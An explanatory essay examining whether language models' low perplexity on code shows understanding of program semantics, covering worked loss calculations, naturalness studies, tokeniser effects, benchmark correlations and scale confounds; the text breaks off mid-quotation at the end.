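# What perplexity can and cannot show about whether a language model understands program semantics

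## Program meaning, perplexity and the claim that links them

A language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next in a text, where a token is a word, part of a word or single symbol. Developers train these models on huge collections of text, including source code. A standard measure of a model is perplexity, a number that falls as the model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. Language models reach low perplexity on code, and some people take that as a sign that the models know what the code does when it runs, which computer scientists call its semantics. That conclusion needs a further argument, because perplexity measures how well a model predicts a program's text, and the program's semantics is determined by that text and the rules of the programming language, whatever the model predicts.

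### What a program means

Here is a program of three lines. It starts with a number already stored in `x`.

```
y = x + 3
x = y + 1
z = x + y
```

The syntax of a programming language determines which strings are valid programs. These lines are valid Python, but `y = + x 3` is not. The semantics determines what happens when a program runs. Its basic notion is the program state, the values of all the variables at one moment. Suppose `x` starts at 2. The first line adds `y` with the value 5, the second changes `x` to 6, and the third adds `z` with the value 11. The execution trace is the sequence of states from start to finish: {x: 2}, then {x: 2, y: 5}, then {x: 6, y: 5}, then {x: 6, y: 5, z: 11}. Anyone who misses the change to `x` in the second line will add 2 and 5 and get 7 for `z` instead of 11.

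Theorists often cut execution finer than whole lines. In small-step semantics, each rule of the language allows one atomic move. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, illustrate the method with a toy language of assignments and additions, close to the one above. They pair the code that remains to run with the current state, call the pair a configuration, and let the rules carry one configuration to the next. For the third line the moves are:

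```
⟨ z = x + y , {x: 6, y: 5} ⟩
⟨ z = 6 + y , {x: 6, y: 5} ⟩
⟨ z = 6 + 5 , {x: 6, y: 5} ⟩
⟨ z = 11    , {x: 6, y: 5} ⟩
⟨ (nothing) , {x: 6, y: 5, z: 11} ⟩
```

The first three steps look up variables and add numbers without changing the state. The fourth, which applies once the right-hand side is a plain number, updates the state. The whole program takes ten steps.

The text by itself does not determine any of this. If the language exchanged the meanings of `+` and `-`, the same three lines would leave `z` at −1. (Thimmaiah and colleagues test language models with exchanges of just this kind.)

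So far there has been one run, from one starting value. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, take the meaning of a program to be the collection of all its traces, one for every input. A coarser definition keeps only the inputs and outputs. If `x` is the input and the final `z` is the output, the three lines compute 2x + 7, and so does this single line:

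```
z = 2 * x + 7
```

The two programs compute the same function with quite different text. They still differ under the trace definition, because the single line never creates `y` and never touches `x`. That difference matters only if later code uses those variables, so whether two programs "do the same thing" always depends on what we choose to observe.

*Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) points out that programming languages offer many ways to write even the simplest computation, yet real code is highly repetitive. It also reports that rewritten versions of existing programs generally had structures that are rarer in practice. A model that has learned what programmers tend to write will therefore often give different probabilities to two programs with the same behaviour, which is correct for the purpose of prediction.

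### Loss and perplexity

Language models are usually trained by next-token prediction, in which the model predicts the next token at each position in a text. The text itself supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label anything by hand. A model with no further training is called a base model.

The loss, or cross-entropy, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

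$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}) \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability of token i given all the tokens before it. For example, the line `z = x + y` has five tokens if each symbol counts as one. Suppose that a model, given the first two lines, assigns the following probabilities (invented for this example).

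| Token | Probability | −ln p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `z` | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| `=` | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| `x` | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| `+` | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| `y` | 0.50 | 0.693 |

The last column adds up to 4.710. Dividing by five gives a loss of 0.942, so the perplexity is e to the power 0.942, or about 2.57. On average, the model did as well as if it had faced 2.57 equally likely options at each token. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave probability 1 to every token that actually appeared. If it gave even one of those tokens probability zero, the perplexity would be infinite.

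Nearly half of the loss comes from `z`, the name of a new variable, and the programmer could have picked almost any other name without changing what the program computes. The number 11 does not appear in the loss calculation. A model could get this loss by working out the values of `x` and `y`, or by having seen many lines that look like this one.

With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 1.36 bits per token, and 2 to the power 1.36 is again 2.57. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) treats the loss as a mean code length, the average number of bits per token needed to store a text compressed using the model's probabilities, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. The same work finds that for some kinds of text the code length keeps falling slowly as the context becomes very long, so the perplexity of a line depends on how much of the surrounding text the model is given.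 Perplexity also depends on how the model splits text into tokens, which is why comparisons between models often use bits per character.

### The claim that good prediction requires understanding

The strongest form of the claim is that every text has a source, such as a person with something to say, an event or a calculation, and that this source explains the patterns in the text. On this view, a model that predicts the text well enough must contain, in some form, a model of the source.

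Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, disagrees with people who dismiss chatbots as autocomplete. In *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, he told the journalist Joshua Rothman (2023) that to be really good at predicting the next word, "you have to understand what's being said. That's the only way." On this view, training a system to predict forces it to understand.

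Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, went further when Dwarkesh Patel asked him in an interview whether a system that learns to predict human text could ever do more than copy humans. Sutskever answered that a system cannot be good at guessing the next token without understanding "the underlying reality" that produced it. He reasoned that predicting text amounts to compressing its statistics, and that this requires understanding what in the world generates them, which for human text includes people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), a talk from the same period, describes prediction as "the way you operationalize understanding", meaning that to measure understanding, one measures prediction.

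Milder versions of the claim are now common in the technical literature. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, states in passing that next-token prediction lets models capture grammar, "semantic correlations, and world knowledge".

Hinton spoke of being "really good" at prediction and Sutskever of predicting "well enough", but neither gave a number, so no measured perplexity can confirm or refute the claim. Code also comes from a programmer rather than from the machine that runs it, so the claim applies to program semantics only if predicting what the programmer will write requires following what the program does.

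Others reject the claim outright. Jin and Rinard describe the opposing hypothesis, which they trace to the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller: a model that learns only from the form of text produces text from surface correlations, and its apparent sophistication comes from the scale of the model and its data. The blog post *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023) compares models with people, and its author remarks on spending much of a typical research meeting doing glorified autocomplete too. Sutskever has since become less optimistic about what training delivers. In a second conversation with Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was talking about finished products, which have a good deal of other training on top of next-token prediction, so he was not retracting his original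 argument, but his remark does separate existing models from the ideal predictor in that argument.

### Predictable code, from 2012 onwards

Software researchers proposed a version of this idea before today's models existed. In *On the Naturalness of Software* (2012), Hindle, Barr and colleagues conjectured that programmers, like speakers, mostly write or say simple, repetitive things, and that simple statistics should therefore predict code. They used n-gram models, which estimate the probability of a token from how often it followed the preceding n − 1 tokens in the training text. They applied these models to ten Java projects, with comments removed, and two standard collections of English. They trained on 90% of the lines, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

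The cross-entropy of English was about 10 bits per token for a model with no context and just under 8 bits with nine tokens of context. Java levelled off after two or three tokens of context, mostly at 3 to 4 bits, and went below 2 bits in some cases. A cross-entropy of 3 to 4 bits is a perplexity of 8 to 16, while the English figure of just under 8 bits is a perplexity a little under 256. Hindle and colleagues suggested that 8 to 16 guesses might well be enough to hit the right next token.

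Java's simpler grammar does not fully explain why it is more predictable than English. If it did, a model trained on one Java project should predict another project just as well, but each model did better on unseen lines from its own project than on any of the other nine. C programs showed the same pattern. The journal version of *On the Naturalness of Software* reports 3 to 4.5 bits within an application domain such as mail or graphics, and medians of 5 to 5.5 bits across domains. Hindle and colleagues also added the n-gram model's guesses to the code suggestions in Eclipse, a programming environment, which produced 33 to 67% more correct suggestions for tokens of up to six characters. About half of the successful ones were project-specific names rather than Java keywords.

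The comparison with English has held up less well. Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019), in *Natural Software Revisited*, removed the tokens that Java's syntax dictates and found the remaining code only slightly more predictable than English. They also noted that the English collections ranged from Saint Augustine to Oscar Wilde, and found that technical English from the programming forum StackOverflow was about as repetitive as code.

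The 2012 result came from models that predict each token from counts of short token sequences. To predict the last token of `z = x + y`, a model with two tokens of context uses only `x +` and its table of counts. It does not represent variables or program states, so it cannot take into account that `x` changed one line earlier. Code was still much easier for such models to predict than general English. Much of code's predictability can therefore be captured without any semantics, and a modern model's low perplexity includes that part.

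Hindle and colleagues cautiously connected predictability with meaning. They hypothesised that semantic properties of programs usually show up in superficial ways that take little computation to detect. One of their examples is the C function `strcat`, which joins two strings without checking that there is room for the result. Its presence is evidence of a possible memory error but does not prove there is one. They called the hypothesis "a leap of faith". It is much weaker than Hinton's or Sutskever's thesis, because it needs only a correlation between how code looks and what it does.

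Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, found such a correlation. They collected 8,296 bug fixes from ten Java projects and scored the code with an n-gram model that also kept counts from nearby code. On average, lines with bugs were less probable than other lines, and the fixes were more probable than the lines they replaced. Inspecting the least probable lines first found about as many bugs for the same inspection effort as following the warnings of two established bug-finding tools. A model's probabilities can therefore carry information about correctness even if the model only counts token sequences and doesn't compute what the code does.

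### Three things that "understands semantics" can mean

People who say a model understands program semantics may mean any of several abilities, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The simplest test is predicting a program's behaviour. Given the three-line program and the input 2, the model answers 11. A stricter test can require the final value of every variable or the full trace, and Thimmaiah and colleagues set both as separate tasks. These are worth distinguishing from predicting the output, since a model may recognise a familiar program and recall what it returns without following the steps in between.

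Another ability is sorting programs by what they do, which means treating equivalent programs alike and detecting edits that change behaviour. A model with this ability would treat the three-line program and `z = 2 * x + 7` as interchangeable ways to compute `z`, and would detect that replacing the final `y` with `x` changes the result from 11 to 12. Textual similarity is misleading in both cases, because the equivalent program looks very different from the original while the faulty one differs from it by a single token.

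The remaining ability is encoding the program state inside the model, for instance that `x` is now 6. As a neural network processes a program, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations. Researchers look for the program state in these activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a given property from them. Here too, a model can have one ability without another, because it might encode the state but not use it when it answers.

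Jin and Rinard's experiment suggests that perplexity can be only loosely related to whether a model writes correct programs. They trained a small model from scratch on half a million short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Between the halfway and three-quarter points of training, perplexity on the reference programs fell, while the share of correct programs that the model wrote rose only from 10% to 25%. In the final quarter, perplexity kept improving at the same rate, but the share of correct programs rose from 25% to over 90%. This was one model and a toy language with no loops or branches, but the perplexity curve alone would not have revealed the change.

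The later sections test these abilities in turn. None of the tests settles whether a model understands in some richer philosophical sense. Rothman reports the sceptics' complaint that neural networks learn from information about a world they do not really inhabit. Such a sceptic could accept that a model passes every test of behaviour, equivalence and internal state, and still deny that it understands anything.

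## Measuring perplexity on code, and how well it predicts coding scores

Researchers can check whether models with lower perplexity on code are also better at programming by comparing many models' perplexities with their scores on coding tests. The check is reliable only if the perplexities are comparable, and published ones rarely are, because they usually come from different tokenisers, files and amounts of context.

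### Bits per character

Tokenisers cut the same text into different numbers of tokens, and a loss per token favours those that cut it finely. Take two models reading the same file. Model A has a loss of 1.2 bits per token, and its tokens average 3 characters. Model B has a loss of 1.5 bits per token, and its tokens average 4 characters. A's perplexity is 2 to the power 1.2, or about 2.30. B's is 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.83, so A looks like the better predictor. But if the file has 12,000 characters, A has to predict 4,000 tokens at a total cost of 4,800 bits, while B has to predict only 3,000 tokens at a cost of 4,500 bits. B predicts the file better. Dividing the total by the number of characters makes this visible:

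$$\text{bits per character} = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})}{\text{number of characters}} = \frac{\text{bits per token}}{\text{characters per token}}$$

A needs 1.2 / 3 = 0.40 bits per character and B needs 1.5 / 4 = 0.375.

Real tokenisers differ by this much. In *Parameter Golf* (2026), a study of a contest to train very small models, a tokeniser with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens averaged about 2.4 bytes per token and one with 8,192 averaged about 3.7. Many researchers report bits per byte instead of bits per character. The two are nearly the same for most code, because every letter, digit or symbol on an English keyboard takes one byte.

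Neither unit is perfectly neutral between tokenisers. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, considered models that have learned nothing and give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Such a model has a loss of 10 bits per token with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, and 13 bits with 8,192. At 2.4 and 3.7 bytes per token, these losses are about 4.2 and 3.5 bits per byte, so the second model scores clearly better although neither has learned anything. Schaeffer and Koyejo also proved that no measure can at once give its best score only to the true probabilities, give identical predictions identical scores, and rate all untrained models as equal. Bits per byte fails the last condition. A small gap between two models with different tokenisers may therefore come from the tokenisers.

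### Code that the models have not seen

A model can predict a file well because it memorised the file during training. The simplest protection is to test on code written after the models' training data ended. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, used GitHub code from June to September 2023, the newest they could get at the time. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, collected repositories created between May and November 2024. A new repository can contain old code, so they also ran MinHash, which finds near-duplicates by comparing short fingerprints of files. They filtered the files with fixed rules because using a language model to judge quality could have favoured models of the same family.

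Another way to avoid testing models on their training data is to select code by licence. Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025), in *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, sampled projects under copyleft licences such as the GPL, because the developers of LLaMA and StarCoder 2 had documented that they left such code out of their training data. They had no such documentation for the other models in the study. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, keep replacing the test set with newly published text. Their July 2026 edition has 500 samples in each of 14 categories, five of which cover source code and its documentation. They warn that even new files may contain copied text, and that future models may train on the test set itself.

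Duplicates in the test set matter too, because a file that appears a hundred times counts a hundred times in the average. Kotti and colleagues removed exact copies, most of which were empty Python package files and empty web pages. They also stripped licence notices and similar headers. In *Perplexed*, Cooper and Scholak (2024) measured the loss of SantaCoder, a code model with 1.1 billion parameters, separately for each kind of token. One of the easiest tokens to predict was "CONDITIONS", which probably came from copyright notices, so such notices can lower the average loss. Nearly all of the ten hardest constructs were in code with syntax errors, which can raise it. Xuyang and colleagues therefore kept only code that parses.

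Ordinary comments affect perplexity less. Kotti and colleagues measured the same files with and without comments, and the median increase from comments ranged from 0% to 0.96% across the models.

### The same context, and base models only

Because a longer context usually lowers the loss, Huang and colleagues gave every model the same window of 1,900 tokens. The window slides forward 512 tokens at a time, and each step scores only the new tokens, so after the first window every scored token has at least 1,388 tokens of context. If they had split files into separate blocks, the first tokens of each block would have had almost no context, which would have raised the loss. Kotti and colleagues used the same method with a window of 2,048 tokens.

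A fixed number of tokens still covers different amounts of text with different tokenisers. A window of 1,900 tokens holds about 5,700 characters for model A in the example above and 7,600 for model B. Tan and colleagues shortened each sample until it fitted within 3,584 tokens under each of eight tokenisers, so that all models read the same text.

The choice of length can change which model compresses text better. Tan and colleagues compared two models of similar size on scientific papers, using the compression rate, which is the size of the text after ideal compression as a percentage of its original size. RWKV7-G1J-7.2B's rate was 0.07 percentage points better than Qwen3-8B-Base's in the second kilobyte of a paper, but 0.37 points worse between 16 and 32 kilobytes.

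All of these comparisons leave out chatbots and other assistants. Huang and colleagues explain that further training fits a model to question-and-answer exchanges, after which it no longer predicts arbitrary text in the same general way. Their results therefore apply to base models, and a product built on one may have quite different coding scores.

Even a careful measurement depends on the test set as much as on the model. Llama 2 13B scored 0.334 bits per character on Huang and colleagues' Python code. Tan and colleagues report that the same model compresses their Python files to 5.62% of the original size, or about 0.45 bits per byte. A figure for one model therefore means little without figures for other models on the same files.

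### Some programming languages are easier to predict

Kotti and colleagues measured how much perplexity varies by programming language. In a 2026 revision of their study, they ran 18 models over 161 files in each of 14 languages. Raw perplexity is not comparable between models, so they ranked the languages separately for each model.

The models' rankings of languages by perplexity were very similar. Shell, the language of command-line scripts, was the hardest to predict for all 18 models. Java was always among the three easiest, with Go and C# close behind, and Python usually came ninth. The median correlation between two models' perplexities across languages was 0.95. The order was also mostly the same on different files. For the nine languages that also appear in an older collection, the rankings from the two collections had a correlation of 0.75.

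The reasons languages differ are less clear. Strongly typed languages, where the programmer's declarations restrict which values can go where, tended to have lower perplexity than scripting languages, and newer languages tended to have lower perplexity than older ones. Kotti and colleagues suggest that types and fixed interfaces reduce the number of legal ways to continue a line, though they did not test this. They found no significant link between a language's perplexity and its share of LLaMA's training data, but with only 14 languages they could easily have missed a moderate one.

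They also measured perplexity per token. A model uses the same tokeniser for every language, but its tokens may be longer in Java than in Shell, so ranking the languages by bits per character could give a different order. The compression rates of Tan and colleagues do agree with the ranking on the languages that both studies cover. Gemma 4 31B, for example, compresses C++ to 3.16% of its original size, JavaScript to 3.70% and Python to 4.15%.

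Kotti and colleagues propose that teams working in low-perplexity languages could rely more on a model's suggestions. This goes further than their evidence allows, because they did not run any generated code, and Java's low perplexity may only reflect how much of its text the syntax determines. Comparisons of perplexity between models should use the same mix of languages for every model, and that mix should match the one in the coding tests.

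### Better predictors scored higher on coding tests

Huang and colleagues tested 31 public models on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, coding and mathematics. For coding, 28 models compressed 98 million characters of recent GitHub code, mainly Python, and then attempted three sets of Python problems. The best known set is HumanEval, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). Each of its 164 hand-written problems has unit tests, which are short checks that run a program and compare its results with the right answers. The other two sets were MBPP, which has short programming tasks, and DS-1000, which covers data science. The score on each set is the pass rate, the share of problems a model solves on its first attempt.

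A correlation of −1 would mean that the models lie exactly on a straight line, with scores rising as bits per character fall. The correlation was −0.903 for HumanEval, −0.916 for MBPP, −0.946 for DS-1000 and −0.937 for the average of the three. Huang and colleagues round the result for each of their areas to about −0.95. These six models give an idea of the pattern:

| Model | Bits per character, Python | Average coding score (%) |
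| --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon 7B | 0.393 | 8.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.334 | 19.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.310 | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.262 | 46.6 |
| StarCoderBase 15.5B | 0.255 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0.225 | 52.0 |

In a straight-line fit to all 28 models, the coding score drops by about 2.4 points for each extra 0.01 bits per character, and actual scores typically differ from the line by about 4 points. The line puts models A and B from the worked example about six points apart, which is not much more than the typical error.

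Some misses are much larger. StarCoderBase predicts Python slightly better than DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B but scores almost 13 points lower. Huang and colleagues noticed that the DeepSeek-Coder models consistently scored above the line. They suspected that the models' training included private data resembling the benchmarks, but had no reliable way to check. Either they are right and the score is misleading, or bits per character did not reflect a real difference in ability.

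The relation also depends on the text. The correlation was much weaker when Huang and colleagues paired knowledge benchmarks with GitHub code, or mathematics benchmarks with general web pages. They call the linear relation a "universal principle", but limit it to well-trained base models and fairly short contexts.

### Newer code models broke the straight line

Xuyang and colleagues repeated the coding comparison with newer code models and found no clear linear relation between perplexity and coding scores. They suspected that the scores were unreliable. A base model may solve a problem but surround its answer with stray text, so the grading software cannot find the program, or it may write a placeholder such as "todo". Other base models had already seen question-and-answer data during training, which gives them an advantage on benchmarks.

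Their remedy was a short round of extra training they call Format Annealing. They assembled 4,995 examples from public sources that the models had probably seen before, removed the placeholders, and rewrote the examples in the benchmarks' format. Each model trained on them for at most four passes, stopping once no more than 1% of its answers to a set of Python problems were empty. StarCoder2-3B's empty answers fell from 136 to 1. The training was meant to teach the format and little else, though programming problems in the benchmarks' own style could also teach some of the skill the benchmarks test.

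They also widened the test to cover writing code, repairing it, explaining it and reasoning about what it does. The combined score weights these four kinds of task equally and covers several programming languages. Across models from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, bits per character had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of this score.

A straight line for the logarithm of the score means that each equal drop in bits per character multiplies the score by the same factor. If a drop of 0.05 takes a model from 10% to 20%, another would take it to 40%. Xuyang and colleagues argue that the earlier straight line was a short stretch of this curve. The case for that exact shape is not strong, however, because they chose the logarithm after comparing both fits, and the errors, 0.057 for the logarithm and 0.115 for the plain score, are in different units. The curve also cannot continue indefinitely,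 since no score can exceed 100%.

The results for single tasks matter more for the question of semantics, and their fits were clearly worse than the fit for the combined score. Code repair was especially noisy, and the researchers attribute this to a small number of difficult test cases. SQL, the database query language, fitted poorly while Python fitted well, probably because the models had trained mostly on Python. McEval, a multi-language benchmark, showed no usable relation, partly because some models filled their answers with repetition and meaningless characters.

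So the figure of −0.956 describes an average over many tasks, in which the oddities of individual tasks partly cancel out. It is much less informative about a particular ability, such as working out what a program returns. Xuyang and colleagues write that the fit is not yet accurate enough to calculate a model's score on any given benchmark.

### Larger models improve on both measures

Correlations like these invite the conclusion that better prediction causes better programming. But a third factor could raise both, and the obvious candidate is scale. Evidence for this goes back to Codex, the family of code models that Chen and colleagues built by training GPT models further on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub. They found that the loss on unseen code fell smoothly as the models grew, according to the formula

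$$L = \left(\frac{N}{5.92 \times 10^{7}}\right)^{-0.13}$$

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only store the vocabulary. Every tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by about 26%. The next table applies the formula to the approximate size of five Codex models and sets the result beside their pass rates on HumanEval.

| Parameters | Loss from the formula | Solved on one attempt (%) |
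| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 million | 1.23 | 2.0 |
| 85 million | 0.95 | 8.2 |
| 300 million | 0.81 | 13.2 |
| 2.5 billion | 0.61 | 21.4 |
| 12 billion | 0.50 | 28.8 |

The two columns are almost perfectly correlated, but model size alone is enough to produce this correlation, whether or not a lower loss improves programming ability.

Coding scores depend on training data as well as model size. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and was trained on a general dataset that was 8% GitHub code, solved 11.6% of the problems, about the same as the 300-million-parameter Codex. Chen and colleagues trained the 12-billion-parameter Codex further on correct, self-contained functions. The resulting model, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of the problems, up from 28.8%, with no change in size.

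In 2026, Tan and colleagues measured compression by 80 base models and fitted a curve based only on parameter count. For the code categories, the curve accounts for 83% of the variation in compression. The predicted compressed size falls from about 7.2% of the original for a model with 1 billion parameters to about 5.1% for one with 32 billion.

They did not compare compression with coding scores, so theirs is only a partial replication of the earlier work. The test they did use was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Models that compressed scientific papers and code better also did better on MMLU, with a rank correlation of −0.884. What stands out is that the choice of text hardly mattered. Each of nine technical categories, four of them code, gave a correlation between −0.853 and −0.883. It is hard to see why skill at predicting C++ should help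 with an exam question about history. A more natural reading is that large, well-trained models do better at both. (The weaker result that Huang and colleagues got from mismatched texts suggests that a match still helps, at least in some sets of models.)

### When scale stays nearly the same

A better test of cause and effect would change how well a model predicts while keeping its size and training data the same. Schaeffer and Koyejo came close to this with 85 models that another researcher had trained. The models share a 24-layer design and were trained on the same documents in the same order, but they use different tokenisers. Schaeffer and Koyejo measured each model's bits per byte on the benchmark problems, each followed by its correct answer. The correlation between bits per byte and benchmark score was −0.28 for HumanEval and −0.22 for MBPP, and the MBPP correlation is statistically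 compatible with zero.

That is a steep fall from −0.9, but some of it was to be expected. Models this similar have similar scores, and the differences between them were only 1.2 to 2.4 times as large as the random variation between repeated runs. Changing the tokeniser also changed the number of parameters, from 0.98 to 1.60 billion. The experiment covers only differences in prediction caused by tokenisers, so it leaves open whether a gain from better learning would carry over to programming. It does show that lower perplexity does not automatically lead to a better coding score.

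Schaeffer and Koyejo explain part of the gap with multiple-choice questions, where the bits a model needs for the correct answer split exactly into two parts: the bits for predicting that the reply will be one of the options, and the bits for choosing the right option. Accuracy depends only on the second part. In 49 trained models, most of the difference in bits per byte between tokenisers came from the first part. The problem is larger for programs, because many different programs pass the same tests and bits per character measure only how well the model predicts the one that somebody wrote.

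Changing the training goal can improve coding scores while worsening bits per byte. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) compares models trained to predict one symbol at a time with models trained to predict several at once. The second group often wrote better code but had worse bits per byte. This is probably because their training no longer aimed purely at predicting the next symbol. The paper uses coding benchmarks as its main measure.

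The relation is much tighter within a single family of models that differ in size and amount of training. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at several stages of training. The probability that a model gave to the reference solutions was a good predictor of how often it solved the problems. When they fitted a formula only to models trained with much less compute, its parameters were almost the same as when they included the models trained with more. The problems were in mathematics, so the result may not transfer to code. Scale also affects both quantities here, because the models differ in size and amount of training. The pattern need not hold during the training of a single model either, as Jin and Rinard found with robot programs.

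### Choosing between models and judging one program

These results support using bits per character to compare base models of the same kind that were trained in similar ways. If the models are all run on recent code in the language of interest, their ranking should resemble their ranking by coding score, provided the gaps are not small. The measurement takes little compute, needs no special prompts, and is easy to repeat with new files. It predicts coding scores much less well when the models differ in their training goal or have been specially prepared for the benchmarks. It also cannot set a threshold below which a model counts as understanding code, because the number changes with the test files and the correlation concerns differences between models.

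Probability is an even weaker guide to whether a single program is correct. Chen and colleagues had Codex-S write 100 programs for each HumanEval problem. For 77.5% of the problems, at least one program passed all the tests. Choosing the program with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%, compared with 37.7% for a single attempt. For the other 33% of problems, the model wrote a correct program but gave a higher average probability to a wrong one.

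## What next-token prediction requires a model to know about behaviour

Bits per character can predict how similar base models rank by coding score, but it does not show how much of a model's loss concerns what programs do. To measure that, we have to separate the loss that no model can avoid from the loss that a better model could avoid.

### The loss that no model can avoid

A programmer who needs a loop counter may call it `i`, `k` or `index`, and no model can predict with certainty which name will appear. Suppose that programmers write `i` half the time and each of the other names a quarter of the time. A model that assigns exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits on the name. This is the entropy of the choice, and the lowest average loss any model can achieve. A model that wrongly favours `k`, assigning it 0.5 and the other two names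 0.25 each, has an average loss of 1.75 bits. The extra 0.25 bits is due to the model's inaccurate probabilities.

The same split holds for a whole text. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write it as

$$L(q) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\,[H(p_x)]}_{\text{entropy of the text}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\,[\mathrm{KL}(p_x \,\|\, q_x)]}_{\text{the model's shortfall}}$$

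x is the text so far, p is the true probability distribution of the next token, and q is the model's distribution. H is the entropy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average increase in log loss from predicting with q instead of p. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

Much of the entropy of code comes from choices that do not affect behaviour. According to *Combining Code Embedding with Static Analysis for Function-Call Completion* (2020), the entropy comes mainly from the names of variables and functions. Comments and layout add more. Knowing exactly what a function does helps a little in predicting its name, since programmers are more likely to call a sorting function `sort_items` than `parse_date`. It does not determine whether they wrote `sort_items`, `sortItems` or `order`.

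The loss on a single token does not show how much of it comes from the model's error and how much from the unpredictability of the text. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that separating the two would require asking people which other words could have come next. For some tokens in code, one can run the program instead.

### Tokens that behaviour determines

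Here is the three-line program from the first section as a function, followed by a unit test:

```
def f(x):
    y = x + 3
    x = y + 1
    return x + y

assert f(2) == 11
```

In a test of the form `f(2) == ...`, the programmer was free to choose the name `f` and the input 2, but only one value after `==` makes the test pass. If the programmer writes a passing test and gives the result as a plain number, the last token has zero entropy, and any loss on it is shortfall. Such a token is behaviour-determined, meaning that a model can predict it reliably only by working out what the program does. The same is true of the output wherever a text contains a deterministic program and its input, followed by its output.

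A model can fall short on such a token because it doesn't know the rules of the language, or because it knows them but fails to carry out the calculation, and the loss is the same in either case. Entropy measures information, not the computation needed to extract it. For example, the output of a program that prints the sum of the first million prime numbers has zero entropy, but a model that must answer immediately, with a fixed amount of computation per token, will probably get it wrong unless it has memorised the number.

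A model can predict some test values without knowing what the code does. For example, it can complete `assert add(2, 3) ==` from the function's name alone. Programmers also write failing tests by mistake, so the entropy of real test values is slightly above zero. Elsewhere in a program, knowing the behaviour makes some tokens more likely but doesn't fully determine the next one. For example, a model that can follow a loop is more likely to predict correctly whether the loop's limit is `n` or `n - 1`.

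### How little these tokens add to the average

Suppose that one token in 1,000 is behaviour-determined, and that a model can only narrow each one down to ten equally likely values. It loses log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits on each of these tokens, or 0.0033 bits per token averaged over all tokens.

Model A in the tokeniser example had a loss of 1.2 bits per token. If it were guessing in this way and then learned to execute every program in the corpus perfectly, its loss would fall to 1.1967 and its perplexity from 2.297 to 2.292. At three characters per token, the gain is 0.0011 bits per character. On the straight line that Huang and colleagues fitted, this corresponds to about a quarter of a point of coding score, far less than the line's typical error. The model would gain more by predicting names slightly better. If a tenth of all tokens are names, saving 0.05 bits on each would lower the loss by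 0.005 bits per token, compared with 0.0033 for perfect execution.

A low loss is therefore not sufficient for knowing behaviour, and it is not necessary either. A predictor could run the code and give probability 1 to the right value at every token determined by behaviour, but spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens everywhere else. It would always be right about behaviour, yet its perplexity would be about 49,500.

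Hinton and Sutskever have a point at the limit. A model with no shortfall must get every behaviour-determined token right, at least in the kind of text on which the loss was measured. When the shortfall is above zero, its average on behaviour-determined tokens can be at most the average over all tokens divided by the behaviour-determined share of the text. If one token in 1,000 is behaviour-determined, the average over all tokens has to drop below 0.0033 bits before the loss alone shows that the model is doing better on those tokens than guessing evenly among ten options.

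Nobody can measure the shortfall that precisely, because nobody knows the entropy of the text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues repeated their calculations for web pages with entropies from 0.26 to 0.33 nats per byte, but they did not estimate the entropy of code. That range is about 0.11 bits wide, roughly a hundred times the 0.0011 bits that separate the guessing model from the one that can execute programs. In the families of public models they studied, making a model ten times larger cut the estimated shortfall by only 36% to 51%.

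Training still pushes the model to predict these tokens better wherever they occur, because a uniform guess among ten options has a loss of 3.32 bits, almost three times model A's average. Developers can also include more of them in the training data, for instance by adding execution traces. But someone who sees only the average loss cannot tell whether the model has learned from them.

### Can text alone teach behaviour?

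The calculation so far assumes that a model could learn to execute programs from text if training pushed it hard enough. Bender and Koller (2020) deny this in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a relation between the form of language and something outside it, usually what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn ...", however much text it gets.

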